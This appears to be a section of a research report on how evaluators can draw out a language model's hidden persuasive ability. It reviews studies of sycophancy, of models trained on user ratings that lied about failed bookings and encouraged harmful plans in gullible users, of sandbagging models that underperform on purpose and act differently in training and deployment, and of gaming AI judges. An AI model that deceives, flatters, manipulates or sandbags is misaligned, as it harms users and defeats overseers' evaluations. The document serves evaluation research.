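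A related problem appeared in ChatGPT after OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The update led ChatGPT to flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

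Automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded. Training a model on attitude ratings and then testing it with attitude ratings has the same weakness.

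### What models learn from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied thumbs-up ratings in a more extreme setting. Language models played the users. A safety-trained Llama model with eight billion weights talked to them, and training then made the answers with a thumbs-up more likely and those with a thumbs-down less likely. After a few rounds, the model had learned several harmful habits:

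- When a booking tool failed, it told the user that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the risks.
- When users wanted to go back to drugs or violence, it encouraged them.

In these runs, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour. The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy-like conversations gullible and gave the others better judgment. The model learned to recognize the gullible users from information about them and encouraged their harmful plans, while behaving well with nearly everyone else. Larger models from Google's Gemma-2 family also learned harmful behaviour in these environments.

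Average attitude change could hide the same pattern. If 2% of listeners moved by 50 points and everyone else didn't move, the average change would be 1 point, which an evaluator could easily mistake for a slight effect on everyone. Looking at the spread of changes as well as the average would help, but a test with 200 people would include only about four of the vulnerable listeners.

Williams and colleagues had no real users, and they say their simulated feedback is plausible only for certain minorities. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested one of their trained models on people. They trained two small models to compete for an audience in sales, elections and social media. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different personalities, who were shown two messages about the same product, candidate or news story. The small models learned to imitate the message that most of these simulated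 people preferred and, in one version of the training, also to predict their comments.

GPT-4o then checked the messages for misrepresented products or disinformation. The results below come from the version trained on comments.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Messages flagged before | Messages flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
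| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models had instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou conclude that competing for an audience makes models less honest, and their abstract reports large relative increases, including 188.6% more disinformation on social media, but most of these start from low rates. The 14% rise in misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches amounts to about three more pitches in a thousand, which could be chance. If GPT-4o checked one message for each of the 1,024 test items, only the near-tripling of disinformation in Qwen's social media posts is clearly larger than chance. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell. The abstract also pairs some gains with increases in dishonesty from a different model or training method.

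The test on people is more useful for elicitation. Participants saw two descriptions of a product and said which would make them more likely to buy it. They chose the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2% (95% interval about 53% to 59%), close to its 55.9% with the simulated audience. So a gain against simulated people can carry over to real ones, at least for adverts. But a choice between two descriptions is easier to influence than a settled opinion. El and Zou also did not measure purchases or run the same test for elections or social media.

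### Checking with people during training

The most direct remedy is to pause training at intervals and test the current version on people. If the simulated score has risen but the effect on people has not, the trainer knows that the model is exploiting flaws in the judge and can go back to an earlier version.

Detecting a 2-point change takes about 1,300 people per version if the residual standard deviation is 18 points. Testing ten versions and the starting model would take 14,300 conversations. At nine minutes each and £12 an hour, wages would be about £26,000, much less than the cost of collecting data for a new reward model. The version with the highest average would then need another test with new listeners, because even if all ten were equally persuasive, the highest average would be about 0.8 points too high by luck.

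These checks would miss polite agreement, because they use the same question right after the same conversation. The evaluator could ask again a month later, preferably in a survey with no visible link to the chatbot. But if only 40% of the effect remains by then, a 2-point difference shrinks to 0.8 points, and detecting it takes about 8,000 people per version. The evaluator could also measure petition signatures or donations, but these depend on willingness to act as well as belief.

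The trainer can also use the new conversations to update the reward model. Gao and colleagues worked out what this should achieve if a and b stay the same and each of r rounds covers an equal share of the distance. The true reward under RL becomes

d(a − b × log d + b × log r),

so the gain from updating is b × d × log r. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, while the cost of new human data doubles each time. This is a derivation, which they did not test. Updating also does nothing about ordinary noise in the scores, which the constant a already reflects.

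### Several judges and automatic filters

Using several AI judges makes it harder for a model to exploit the quirks of one. How much harder depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. If each judge's error has standard deviation s and any two judges' errors have correlation c, the average of m judges has an error of

s × √(c + (1 − c)/m).

If s is 6 points and five judges make independent errors, their average is typically off by 2.7 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is off by 4.6, and even an unlimited number of judges would leave an error of 4.2. Language models agree with one another more than with people, so shared errors are likely. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that ensembles can reduce overoptimization, including a paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title states that ensembles do not eliminate it.

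Five judges also take about five times as much computation. A stricter version uses the lowest of the five scores, so a reply must score well with every judge. This protects better against gaming, but it may reject an unusual argument that people would find convincing, and so may underestimate the model's persuasive ability.

Williams and colleagues tried using GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations in which the assistant had behaved harmfully, whatever the user's rating. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch. They also tried mixing in safety training data. Even when this made up 75% of the data, the model still behaved harmfully in the therapy-like conversations, while its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language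 improved.

Detectors based on a model's internal activity may not help either. Wen and colleagues adapted one that had been almost perfect at spotting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own RL-trained model.

### Limiting how far the model moves

A trainer can discourage large changes by subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward:

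training reward = proxy score − λ × KL

The penalty adds little computation to training. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, it worked much like stopping training early, and the true reward at a given divergence was no better with the penalty than without it. They caution that this result may depend on their settings. The trainer still has to choose λ, and can't know where the true reward peaks without human data.

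Stopping optimization too soon is acceptable for a developer who wants a well-behaved product, but it leads an evaluator to underestimate the model. Under the rule proposed by Aouad and colleagues, doubling the maximum gain requires four times the divergence. Rare strategies require especially large divergence. If the starting model uses a brilliant strategy once in a million conversations, using it in every conversation requires log 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 nats. A limit of 2 nats would allow it in at most about 18% of conversations, even if the reward model scored it perfectly.

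### The price of requiring accuracy

None of these limits stops a model from persuading people with false claims, because false claims can produce real attitude change. The trainer has to add accuracy to the reward, either by subtracting points for false claims or by discarding replies that fail a fact-check. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their reward model made the open models slightly less accurate, so this may be necessary even under mild optimization.

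Checking every claim by hand would be slow, since a run with 32,000 conversations would produce about 160,000 claims at the British experiments' rate of roughly five per conversation. An automatic checker can handle that many, but it gives the model another proxy to game. A model can avoid false statements by being vague, or it can mislead with true ones by leaving out the risks, as the models trained by Williams and colleagues did.

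The constraint may also lower measured ability even if false replies are, on average, no more persuasive than true ones. Suppose 4 of 12 candidate replies contain a false claim. Discarding them lowers the expected advantage of the best reply from 1.63 to 1.42 standard deviations, a loss of about 13%. A cautious model may also make fewer claims. If each extra claim really adds the 0.30 points that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated, making five fewer would reduce persuasion by 1.5 points.

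A dishonest group would not require its model to be accurate, so an evaluator assessing what such a group could do should report the result without that constraint. Training a second version with the constraint and testing both on people would show how much less persuasive the model is when it has to be accurate.

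## Can weak supervision unlock a model that is holding back?

An evaluator of persuasion can easily obtain mediocre speeches for a model to imitate and AI judges that often misjudge what persuades people. Neither is good for teaching a model a skill it lacks, but a model that is holding back already has the skill, so training only has to make the model use it. A mediocre speech can show the model that it should argue one side, even if the speech contains no tactic worth copying.

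Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave this idea its first large test at OpenAI. They fine-tuned strong models on labels from much weaker ones and measured the share of the performance gap that training recovered:

(strong model after weak training − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak supervisor)

When supervised by a model at the level of the much older GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap on language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text. Burns and colleagues argue that the strong model already represents the task well, so the labels only need to draw out what it knows. Strong models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

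Later work has improved on these figures in some settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes two researchers who spent a week tuning earlier methods on small open models and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 97% in five days. Their best method recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on code, but produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude copies could also send each idea to a server that scored it against correct answers. A similar server for persuasion would need a supply of human listeners.

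### Models trained to do badly

The strong models in those experiments were not sandbagging. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) studied models that researchers had trained to sandbag. The tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming.

The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* describes the experiment as a game between two teams. The red team trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to give plausible but deliberately wrong answers when its standing instructions called for them. The model did so in up to 90% of cases. The blue team tried to recover the model's real ability with a weaker supervisor, either GPT-4o-mini or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, and ten answers it knew to be correct. The red team knew how the blue team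 would train the model and could prepare the model against it, which should make the results conservative.

The table gives the recovery figures that The Decoder reports.

| Training | Share of full ability recovered |
|---|---|
| SFT on GPT-4o-mini's answers | 85% to 94% |
| SFT on Llama-3.1-8B's answers | Only 40% on mathematics |
| SFT on the ten correct answers | 83% to 99% |
| RL on a weak supervisor's scores | Usually little or nothing |
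| RL on the ten correct examples | Failed |
| SFT on weak answers, then RL | 88% to 99%, even with Llama-3.1-8B |

SFT worked well when the supervisor was only moderately weaker than the model. One likely reason, as with the password-locked models, is that a weaker model's mistakes are hard for a strong model to learn. Burns and colleagues found that their larger models made the same errors as the supervisor less often than smaller ones, although they trained both to imitate it. A supervisor that is wrong most of the time is a bigger problem, because the model can fit many demonstrations by continuing to answer badly.

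RL on its own failed for a different reason. A sandbagging model starts by giving mostly wrong answers, and the supervisor cannot reliably tell which answers are right, so training reinforces the wrong answers that look most convincing. Ryd and colleagues report that in almost every run without SFT, the score rose while accuracy stayed the same. With the ten verified examples, the scores were reliable, but RL still failed because the model almost never gave a correct answer to reinforce.

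### Why the order matters

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, offer a formula that helps explain why SFT followed by RL succeeded. They analyse a simplified version of GRPO in which each answer is either good or bad and a grader passes or fails it. Let g be the share of good answers and s the standard deviation of the grader's scores. J is the grader's pass rate for good answers minus its pass rate for bad ones. The share of good answers then grows at a speed proportional to

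(J / s) × g² × (1 − g)².

If J is positive, good answers gradually take over, and grading errors mainly slow this down. If J is zero, training has no consistent direction. If J is negative, training eliminates the good answers. Rad and colleagues found the same reversal at J = 0 when they trained a small model to write code and added artificial errors to its scores.

Suppose a supervisor passes 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, so J = 0.5, and a sandbagging model gives a good answer 1% of the time. SFT on demonstrations that are good 40% of the time might raise the model's rate to 40%. In the formula, g² × (1 − g)² would then rise from about 0.0001 to 0.058, and RL would improve the model more than 500 times as fast as it would have before SFT.

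Without SFT, the model has much more time to discover bad answers that the supervisor accepts. If it learns to write bad answers that pass 85% of the time, J falls to 0.80 − 0.85 = −0.05 and RL starts to train the model away from good answers. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that every answer is either good or bad. But the example is consistent with Ryd and colleagues' finding that SFT got the model to attempt correct answers, which RL could then reinforce.

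The Decoder reports that combining SFT with RL also worked on a test model that had already learned to deceive its supervisor. SFT weakened this skill at deception enough for RL to recover the model's real ability.

### When the model recognises its training

All of this depends on the model being unable to tell training from later use, because RL scores only the answers a model gives during training. A model that answers correctly in training and badly afterwards earns the same reward as one that always answers correctly, so RL does not favour the second.

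Ryd and colleagues tested this by giving the sandbagging model cues about whether it was in training or deployment. The Decoder reports that, with the very weak supervisor, recovery fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics and from 99% to 60% on science. In some runs, SFT reduced the sandbagging and RL then partly restored it, because the model learned to do well in training while still doing badly in deployment. The researchers conclude that developers should make training and deployment indistinguishable to the model, which in practice means using the same instructions, formats and background information in both.

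The test models may also be easier to fix than a model that learned to sandbag by itself, because behaviour instilled by narrow training may be more superficial. The tasks were short and each problem had a single answer, whereas a persuader can hold back at any point in a conversation.

### What a single correct example recovered

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran another contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had to identify those two, but it classified only two of the five models correctly, even after the rules allowed it to train them. Training was much better at recovering the hidden ability than at identifying the models that hid it.

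For each task, the investigators took one transcript of a Claude model solving a problem that the tested model had struggled with. They fine-tuned the tested model on that transcript repeatedly and kept the version that improved most. Cedar, a sandbagging model that underperformed on many tasks, always ended up scoring higher than it did with its password. Oak, the other sandbagging model, held back only on a set of computer-security exercises. After the contest, the researchers found that one transcript raised Oak's accuracy on those exercises by about 35 percentage points.

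Oak's password raised its accuracy by only 13 points, so at least 22 of the 35 points came from something other than removing the lock. The transcript may have taught the model something, or brought out an ability that nobody had deliberately hidden. Honest models improved too, one by 10 points on difficult science questions. At noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always responded the same way and the transcript contained a winning sequence of moves. The transcript supplied the answer there, as the French dictionary does in the definition of a reasonable prompt.

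Training on one task sometimes released ability on others. After training on one science transcript, Cedar improved by 17 points on the security exercises and 41 on noughts and crosses. Oak improved by 7 points on a set of reasoning problems after training on one of them, but did not improve on the security exercises. If a model held back only when asked to persuade, training it on mathematics or code might therefore not reveal its persuasive ability.

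Teaching the two sandbagging models to stop refusing harmful requests did not improve them either, and accuracy on most tasks fell. If an evaluator removes a model's refusals before a persuasion test, the model could still argue badly on purpose.

Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that sandbag because of their own goals or reasoning. Both of their password-locked models also came from the same Llama model, and every task had a clear correct answer. They say that gold-standard demonstrations may be impossible to produce for open-ended tasks. They suggest RL as an alternative if someone can reliably judge the quality of the output, which is the hardest condition for persuasion to meet.

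### Getting a persuader to try

None of these experiments tested persuasion, so any conclusion about it is an inference. The technique that carries over best is using weak demonstrations to get a model to attempt the task. Campaign speeches, winning forum comments and essays by smaller models could all serve as demonstrations, and they are easy to find. A model that presents both sides when told to argue for one is probably still able to argue for one, and fine-tuning it on a few one-sided speeches might be enough to make it do so.

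The tiny gain from SFT in the British political experiments is not strong evidence that weak supervision can't unlock a model that is holding back. Hackenburg and colleagues trained models that already argued their assigned side, so the demonstrations had little unwillingness to remove.

Weak demonstrations would improve a model less if it argues the assigned side but deliberately writes mediocre arguments. A weak mathematics supervisor solves some problems that the sandbagging model gets wrong, so the model has to change to imitate it. But if a model holds back by writing about as persuasively as an ordinary person, it can imitate ordinary people without trying any harder. The password-locked models improved only slightly when researchers trained them on more answers of the kind they already gave.

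The demonstrations therefore have to be better than the model's held-back performance, though they can be much worse than its best. In the British comparison with human persuaders, members of the public had an effect of 4.7 points, coached debaters 9.7 and AI 12.9. If a model were holding back at 5 points, training it on transcripts from the public would probably achieve little, but training it on the debaters' transcripts might draw out the ability it is withholding. An evaluator can check for a gap that large with about 200 listeners per group.

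The success of SFT on ten correct answers suggests another approach, which is to verify a very small set of examples thoroughly. An evaluator could show each of 100 short written arguments to 81 readers. If the arguments' true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, and individual ratings have 18 points of noise, each average would have an error of 2 points. The correlation between the averages and true quality would be 2 / √(2² + 2²) ≈ 0.71, and the ten highest-scoring arguments would be better than the rest of the pool's average by roughly

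1.75 × 0.71 × 2 ≈ 2.5 points.

This takes 8,100 readings, which a government institute can afford. But the ten correct answers in mathematics were as good as any answer could be, while these ten arguments would only be the best of a particular hundred. The model could be holding back an argument far better than all of them, and RL would have to find it.

### Scoring the persuader's attempts

RL can find persuasive behaviour only if the score favours more persuasive replies, and the analogy with mathematics is weakest here. In the forum test of AI judges, good and bad replies were equally common, so J equals Cohen's kappa. That makes J about 0.18 for GPT-5.5, the best judge, and 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini, the better of the two supervisors in the sandbagging experiments. Both values are positive, so in the simplified theory RL would still improve the persuader, but slowly. The true values may be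 higher, because luck affected which replies won over a poster. They may also be lower when all the replies come from one model and differ little in quality.

Experiments with code suggest how much error RL can tolerate. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an eight-billion-weight model on programming problems and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of answers. Reversing them with probability p multiplies the average training signal by 1 − 2p, so it still points in the right direction as long as p is below 50%. At error rates up to 20%, the trained model's score stayed within about 1 percentage point of the score without errors, and at 30% within about 2, although the margins of error allow for larger losses. The score dropped substantially at 40%, which is close to GPT-5.5's 41% error rate on the forum replies.

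These artificial errors were random and were redrawn each time a problem came up. But an AI judge makes some mistakes consistently, and a model can learn to exploit those. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the program tests with AI judges, which read the code and predicted whether it would pass. The final scores below are the best each version reached on new problems.

| Source of the reward | Best score |
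|---|---|
| No training | 0.487 |
| AI judge with 4 billion weights | 0.704 |
| AI judge with 30 billion weights | 0.871 |
| Running the tests | 0.900 |

The larger judge produced about 93% of the improvement that real tests did, and the smaller one about 53%. The exact shares are uncertain because there was only one run with each judge. But both judges could read the tests and only had to predict what the code would do. A judge of persuasion has no equivalent of the tests and has to predict how a stranger will react, which the text alone does not determine.

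That difference could undo the benefit of starting with SFT. In mathematics, once the model starts giving correct answers, even a weak supervisor may recognise enough of them for RL to favour honest attempts over convincing mistakes. In persuasion, the model may start writing excellent arguments while the judge still prefers replies with impressive credentials, and RL would then train away the skill that SFT had released. The poor recovery on chatbot preferences somewhat supports this worry, since preferences resemble persuasion more than mathematics does. However, Burns and colleagues measured how well their models judged answers, and a model may be better at writing persuasively than at predicting what people will prefer.

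A reward model trained on changes in people's attitudes is a more promising source of scores. When Hackenburg and colleagues used one to choose among replies, two open models became more persuasive to real people. Based on this evidence, the most plausible recipe would be SFT on demonstrations more persuasive than what the model writes while holding back, followed by RL against such a reward model, with regular tests on people.

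The evaluator also has to decide when to stop imitating weak demonstrations. Burns and colleagues found that large models often improved early in training and then got worse as they learned the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best point would have increased recovery by about 15 percentage points on language tasks, but finding that point required correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from theory that the supervisor needs to be accurate and well calibrated, and that the stronger model should not train on the supervisor's labels for too long. For persuasion, a short SFT stage is probably safer, since its main purpose is to get the model to try.

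### Simulated listeners and real ones

Persuasion also makes it harder to hide the difference between training and testing. A cheap training run would use simulated listeners, while the final test would use people. Real participants misspell words, change the subject and reply with "ok", so a model might learn to tell them apart from simulated listeners. It could then argue well in training and badly in the test, leading the evaluator to underestimate how persuasive it can be.

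Using the same instructions and chat format in training and test conversations would remove the most obvious cues for telling them apart. The evaluator could also begin training conversations with messages that real participants wrote in earlier studies. Neither step would guarantee success, because later replies in training would still be simulated. Including some live human conversations in training would make the difference harder to exploit, though each would cost as much as a test conversation.

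Researchers could test the whole argument by password-locking a persuasive model, then training the locked model with SFT alone, RL alone and the two together. They could compare the three resulting models with the locked model, the unlocked model and a control group. If the original model's effect on people were 10 points with the password and 5 without it, six groups of 200 people would be enough to detect a 5-point difference between any two groups. At nine minutes per conversation and £12 an hour, the listeners' wages would come to about £2,160. The experiment would show whether weak supervision can release a substantial part of a hidden persuasive skill. Telling 88% recovery from full recovery would be much harder, because detecting a difference of only 0.6 points would take about 14,000 people per group.

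## How can an evaluator tell whether the elicitation worked?

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model to argue for a higher minimum wage and tests it on new listeners. The original model has an effect of 8 points and the trained one 12, a difference too large to be due to chance. The evaluator now knows that the trained model can persuade people this well. If both had scored 8, the evaluator would know much less, because the original may have had no more ability to bring out or the training may have been bad.

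If the model persuades real people more after fine-tuning than before, that counts as success even if the AI judge was poor and the demonstrations were mediocre. The evaluator only has to check that listeners weren't just agreeing out of politeness, and confirm the result on listeners who played no part in choosing the winning version. A null result, meaning no detectable gain, is less conclusive because poor training or a poor test could also produce one.

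### How much should a null result change the estimate?

Suppose the evaluator starts out thinking it equally likely that the model does or does not have a hidden persuasive ability. Let s be the chance that the training and the test together would reveal the ability if it existed, and suppose there is a 5% chance of a false gain if it did not. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a null result that the ability exists is

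(1 − s) / ((1 − s) + 0.95).

If s is 0.9, the probability falls from 50% to about 10%. If s is 0.3, it falls only to 42%, so the evaluator has learned little.

Trying again helps if the attempts fail for different reasons. If five independent attempts each have a 30% chance of revealing the ability, there is an 83% chance that at least one will. Five runs against the same AI judge are not independent, because the judge's mistakes affect all of them, so it is better to vary the source of the scores or examples. More attempts also raise the chance of a false gain (to about 23% for five), which is another reason to retest any attempt that shows a gain.

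### What a null result needs

It needs enough listeners to rule out a gain that would matter. When Dalmiere and colleagues planned their study of successive training stages, they expected a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. They took this from an earlier experiment in which access to personal information raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%, using the conversion

ln(1.812) × √3 / π ≈ 0.33.

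They calculated that five groups would need 731 people, and recruited 835. With about 167 people per group, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.31 standard deviations. The study could therefore detect the 0.30 gain from imitating persuasive arguments, but would probably have missed a gain half that size from the final stage, training on pairs.

An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by deciding beforehand how large a gain would matter, then checking whether the whole 95% interval lies below that limit. If the limit is 2 points and the true gain is zero, testing about 1,300 people per version gives an 80% chance that the interval will lie below the limit, assuming the 18 points of noise used earlier.

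The training must also have had a fair chance of working. Dalmiere and colleagues tried several settings at each stage and chose between them by having another model, DeepSeek-V3, judge whether the output was coherent or gibberish. This guards against a broken model but doesn't measure persuasiveness, so better settings for the final stage might have produced a larger gain.

The training reward gives a partial check. If it did not rise on new conversations, the training failed, and the null result is weak evidence about the model's persuasive ability. If the reward rose but listeners did not move further, the model probably learned to game the proxy. It also helps to read some of the replies, since a model that still presents both sides has not yet tried to persuade.

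The test itself can also fail, for instance if most participants already agreed with the position and could not move much further toward it. An evaluator can check for this by including a second model known to be several points more persuasive. If the test cannot detect that difference, it could not have detected a similar gain from training.

The most useful evidence would be that the same training can recover a persuasive skill that researchers have deliberately hidden in a similar model. Without that evidence, an evaluator can only guess how likely the training is to reveal an ability the model has. After a well-run null result, the evaluator can still report that particular methods, on a particular budget, raised persuasion by less than 2 points. This is a narrower claim than saying the model has no further persuasive ability.

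### Did training elicit the ability or teach it?

When training produces a gain, the evaluator may want to know whether the model already had the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this is often unclear even when fine-tuning undoes safety training, because the fine-tuning might bring out a hidden ability or restore one that the safety training had removed. Unless the model was password-locked, the evaluator has to rely on indirect signs.

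**Amount of data.** A model that becomes much more persuasive after ten examples probably had most of the skill already. But a little data can teach something new if the task is narrow enough, as when models learned a winning sequence at noughts and crosses from one transcript. A model could likewise pick up a striking statistic about the minimum wage from a single speech. Needing a lot of data doesn't prove that the training taught a new skill, either. Ratings of persuasion are so noisy that a model may need thousands of conversations just to learn which of its existing habits to use more often.

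**Speed of the gain.** An early jump followed by a plateau suggests elicitation, and a slow, steady climb suggests learning. RL can make this pattern unreliable, because it may take a long time to elicit a skill that the model rarely uses, and learning can also be sudden. The programming model described earlier stayed below 1% for hundreds of steps before it suddenly improved. Measuring the curve is expensive for persuasion because each point needs its own listeners. An evaluator could estimate most of the curve with a reward model and check a few points with people.

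An evaluator can check whether the improvement spreads to untrained issues, but neither result is conclusive. If training on the minimum wage also makes the model better at arguing for nuclear disarmament, the training did more than teach facts about wages. It may still have taught a general tactic, such as giving more evidence in each reply, rather than elicited an ability the model already had. If the improvement doesn't spread, the model may still have the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on subjects outside the locked ones was not very effective at unlocking the skill, although the model certainly had it.

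Differences in willingness may also explain some of the spread. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a small Qwen model on harmless persuasion data made it try to persuade more often on most kinds of topic, including clearly harmful ones. Adjusting the model's internal activity instead of its weights raised the rate only slightly, and only on some topics. These results cover only how often the model tried to persuade, so they don't show whether it got any better at it.

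The two can be separated with a simple sum. If a model has no effect when it declines to argue, then

average effect = share of conversations in which it argues × effect when it argues.

Suppose the model argues its side in 60% of conversations before training and 95% afterwards, and that it shifts people's views by 10 points when it argues and not at all when it declines. The average effect rises from 6 to 9.5 points, although the model argues no better than before. Real data would be less tidy, because the issues on which a model declines to argue may also be the ones on which people are hardest to persuade.

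A more direct check is to have the reward model pick the best of 12 replies from the original model. If that reply persuades people as well as the fine-tuned model's replies do, the original model could already write replies that good, and fine-tuning may not have taught it anything. If it is less persuasive, the result is harder to interpret, because the original model may write better replies only once in a thousand attempts, or the reward model may have failed to pick them out.

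The evaluator can also give the same training to a similar model that nobody suspects of holding back. Honest models sometimes improved too in the auditing games run by Taylor and colleagues, so a gain alone proves little. If both models gain 4 points, the gain is no evidence that either was holding back. A much larger gain in the suspected model would be more suspicious, though the two may differ in how well they learn.

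### When the distinction matters

Whether a skill appears only after fine-tuning matters when the evaluator is judging a model as released. If people can only reach the model through a chat window, they can't use a skill that appears after 50,000 training conversations. The same applies to a model that might use persuasion for its own ends, since it can only use the skills it has.

The distinction between teaching and elicitation hardly matters to an evaluator who wants to know what a misuser could build. Someone with a copy of the weights can do either, and listeners are affected in both cases. The evaluator then has to match the misuser's resources. A small group could train on public forum comments and use an AI judge, but collecting 56,283 rated conversations would cost the group about £101,000 in wages. A government or a large company could easily pay that.

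Many models fall between these cases, because a developer may keep the weights private but sell a fine-tuning service, or thieves may steal them. An evaluator can report persuasion scores for both the original model with the best available prompts and the best version after training. The difference is how much persuasive ability someone gains from being able to train the model.

### A direct test with a locked persuader

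No published experiment appears to have locked persuasive skill behind a password and then tried to recover it. The study by Dalmiere and colleagues comes closest, because their model refused to write persuasively until they trained it. But they had no version of the model known to show its full ability, so the share of that ability the training recovered is unknown. The proposal below expands the small password-lock experiment suggested earlier to cover every substitute.

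The researchers would start with an open model that argues well when told to, and password-lock it in the usual way. They would use the model's own answers to its best prompt as the training examples for prompts that contain the password. They should not use a reward model to choose those answers, because the ceiling would then partly reflect that reward model's preferences and favour elicitation methods that train against it.

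The answers without the password would come from a much weaker model that still argues the assigned side. If those answers presented both sides, training on almost any one-sided speech might unlock the model, and the test would measure only the model's willingness to take a side. Imitating a real weaker model also makes the test more demanding. Taylor and colleagues found that sandbagging was harder to detect in models trained this way than in models trained to reproduce the effects of an instruction to underperform.

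Evaluators need to test on people that the password lock works before anyone tries to break it. Taylor and colleagues required their sandbagging models to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task with the password than without it, and the difference had to be statistically significant on 100 questions. They also required that the password itself give no help with the task. For persuasion, a reasonable equivalent would be a statistically significant gap of about 5 points.

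Using different issues for training and testing would prevent the model from learning the test topics during training. Greenblatt and colleagues used 10% of their problems to train the weak model, 40% for locking, 30% for unlocking and 20% for testing. The same split of the 707 political positions from the British experiments would give about 71, 283, 212 and 141 positions.

The test would then compare nine groups of listeners:

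| What listeners talk to | Purpose |
|---|---|
| A model discussing a neutral topic | Control group |
| Locked model without the password | Starting point |
| Locked model with the password | Ceiling |
| Locked model after more training on weak answers | Shows whether any further training loosens the lock |
| Locked model after SFT on its own password answers | Shows whether ideal demonstrations open the lock |
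| Locked model after SFT on human records | First substitute |
| The same, followed by RL against a reward model trained on attitude change | Second substitute |
| The same SFT, followed by RL against an AI judge | Third substitute |
| The same SFT, followed by RL against a simulated listener | Fourth substitute |

All three RL versions start from the version trained on human records because RL often fails when the model never makes a good attempt. The comparison therefore shows what each kind of score adds to imitation. Researchers would need three more groups to test whether the scores work by themselves.

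The main outcome would be agreement on the 0–100 scale immediately after the conversation, adjusted for initial agreement. The researchers would use this to calculate the share of the gap recovered, replacing accuracy with persuasive effects in Le and colleagues' formula. The control group cancels out of that formula, but the researchers would still need it to report each version's persuasive effect.

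Groups of 200 would be large enough to confirm that the lock works, but too small to measure the share of skill recovered. With a 5-point gap and 18 points of noise, the estimated share for a version that recovered half the skill would have a 95% interval of about ±61 percentage points. With 2,000 people per group, the interval would shrink to about ±19, and there would be an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.6 points between two substitutes, which is about a third of the gap. Nine groups of this size would need 18,000 listeners, whose wages would total about £32,400 at the rates used earlier. Data for the reward model would cost extra.

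Random variation between training runs could matter as much as the number of listeners. The researchers could train four copies of each version and give 500 listeners to each copy. If the copies' true effects varied with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of four would have a standard error of 0.5 points from training, compared with 0.4 from the listeners. The interval would widen from ±19 to about ±28, and training more copies would narrow it more effectively than recruiting more listeners.

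If training on ideal demonstrations unlocked the model but training against the AI judge did not, evaluators would have good reason to distrust null results from that judge. Success with the judge would be less conclusive. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that results depend on how well the model is locked as well as on the elicitation method. Training against a judge that recovers 80% of a planted skill could do much worse on a model that developed its own way of holding back. The test also covers only skills that some prompt could reveal, so it cannot measure how much training could improve a model's persuasiveness by teaching it new skills.

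### What developers and regulators do now

Developers' published evaluations contain little evidence of fine-tuning for persuasion. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the elicitation methods that eight AI companies reported for models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic reported using "helpful-only" versions, models with little or no training to refuse, in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI also reported custom training of this kind but did not specify which evaluations used it. The methods listed for Google DeepMind were prompting, extra attempts, tools, and software that helps the model work through a task.

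None of the entries mentions persuasion. The comparison covers 2025 models, all of which now have successors, and a company may do more than it publishes. A helpful-only version would solve only part of the problem, because it might agree to argue but still argue badly.

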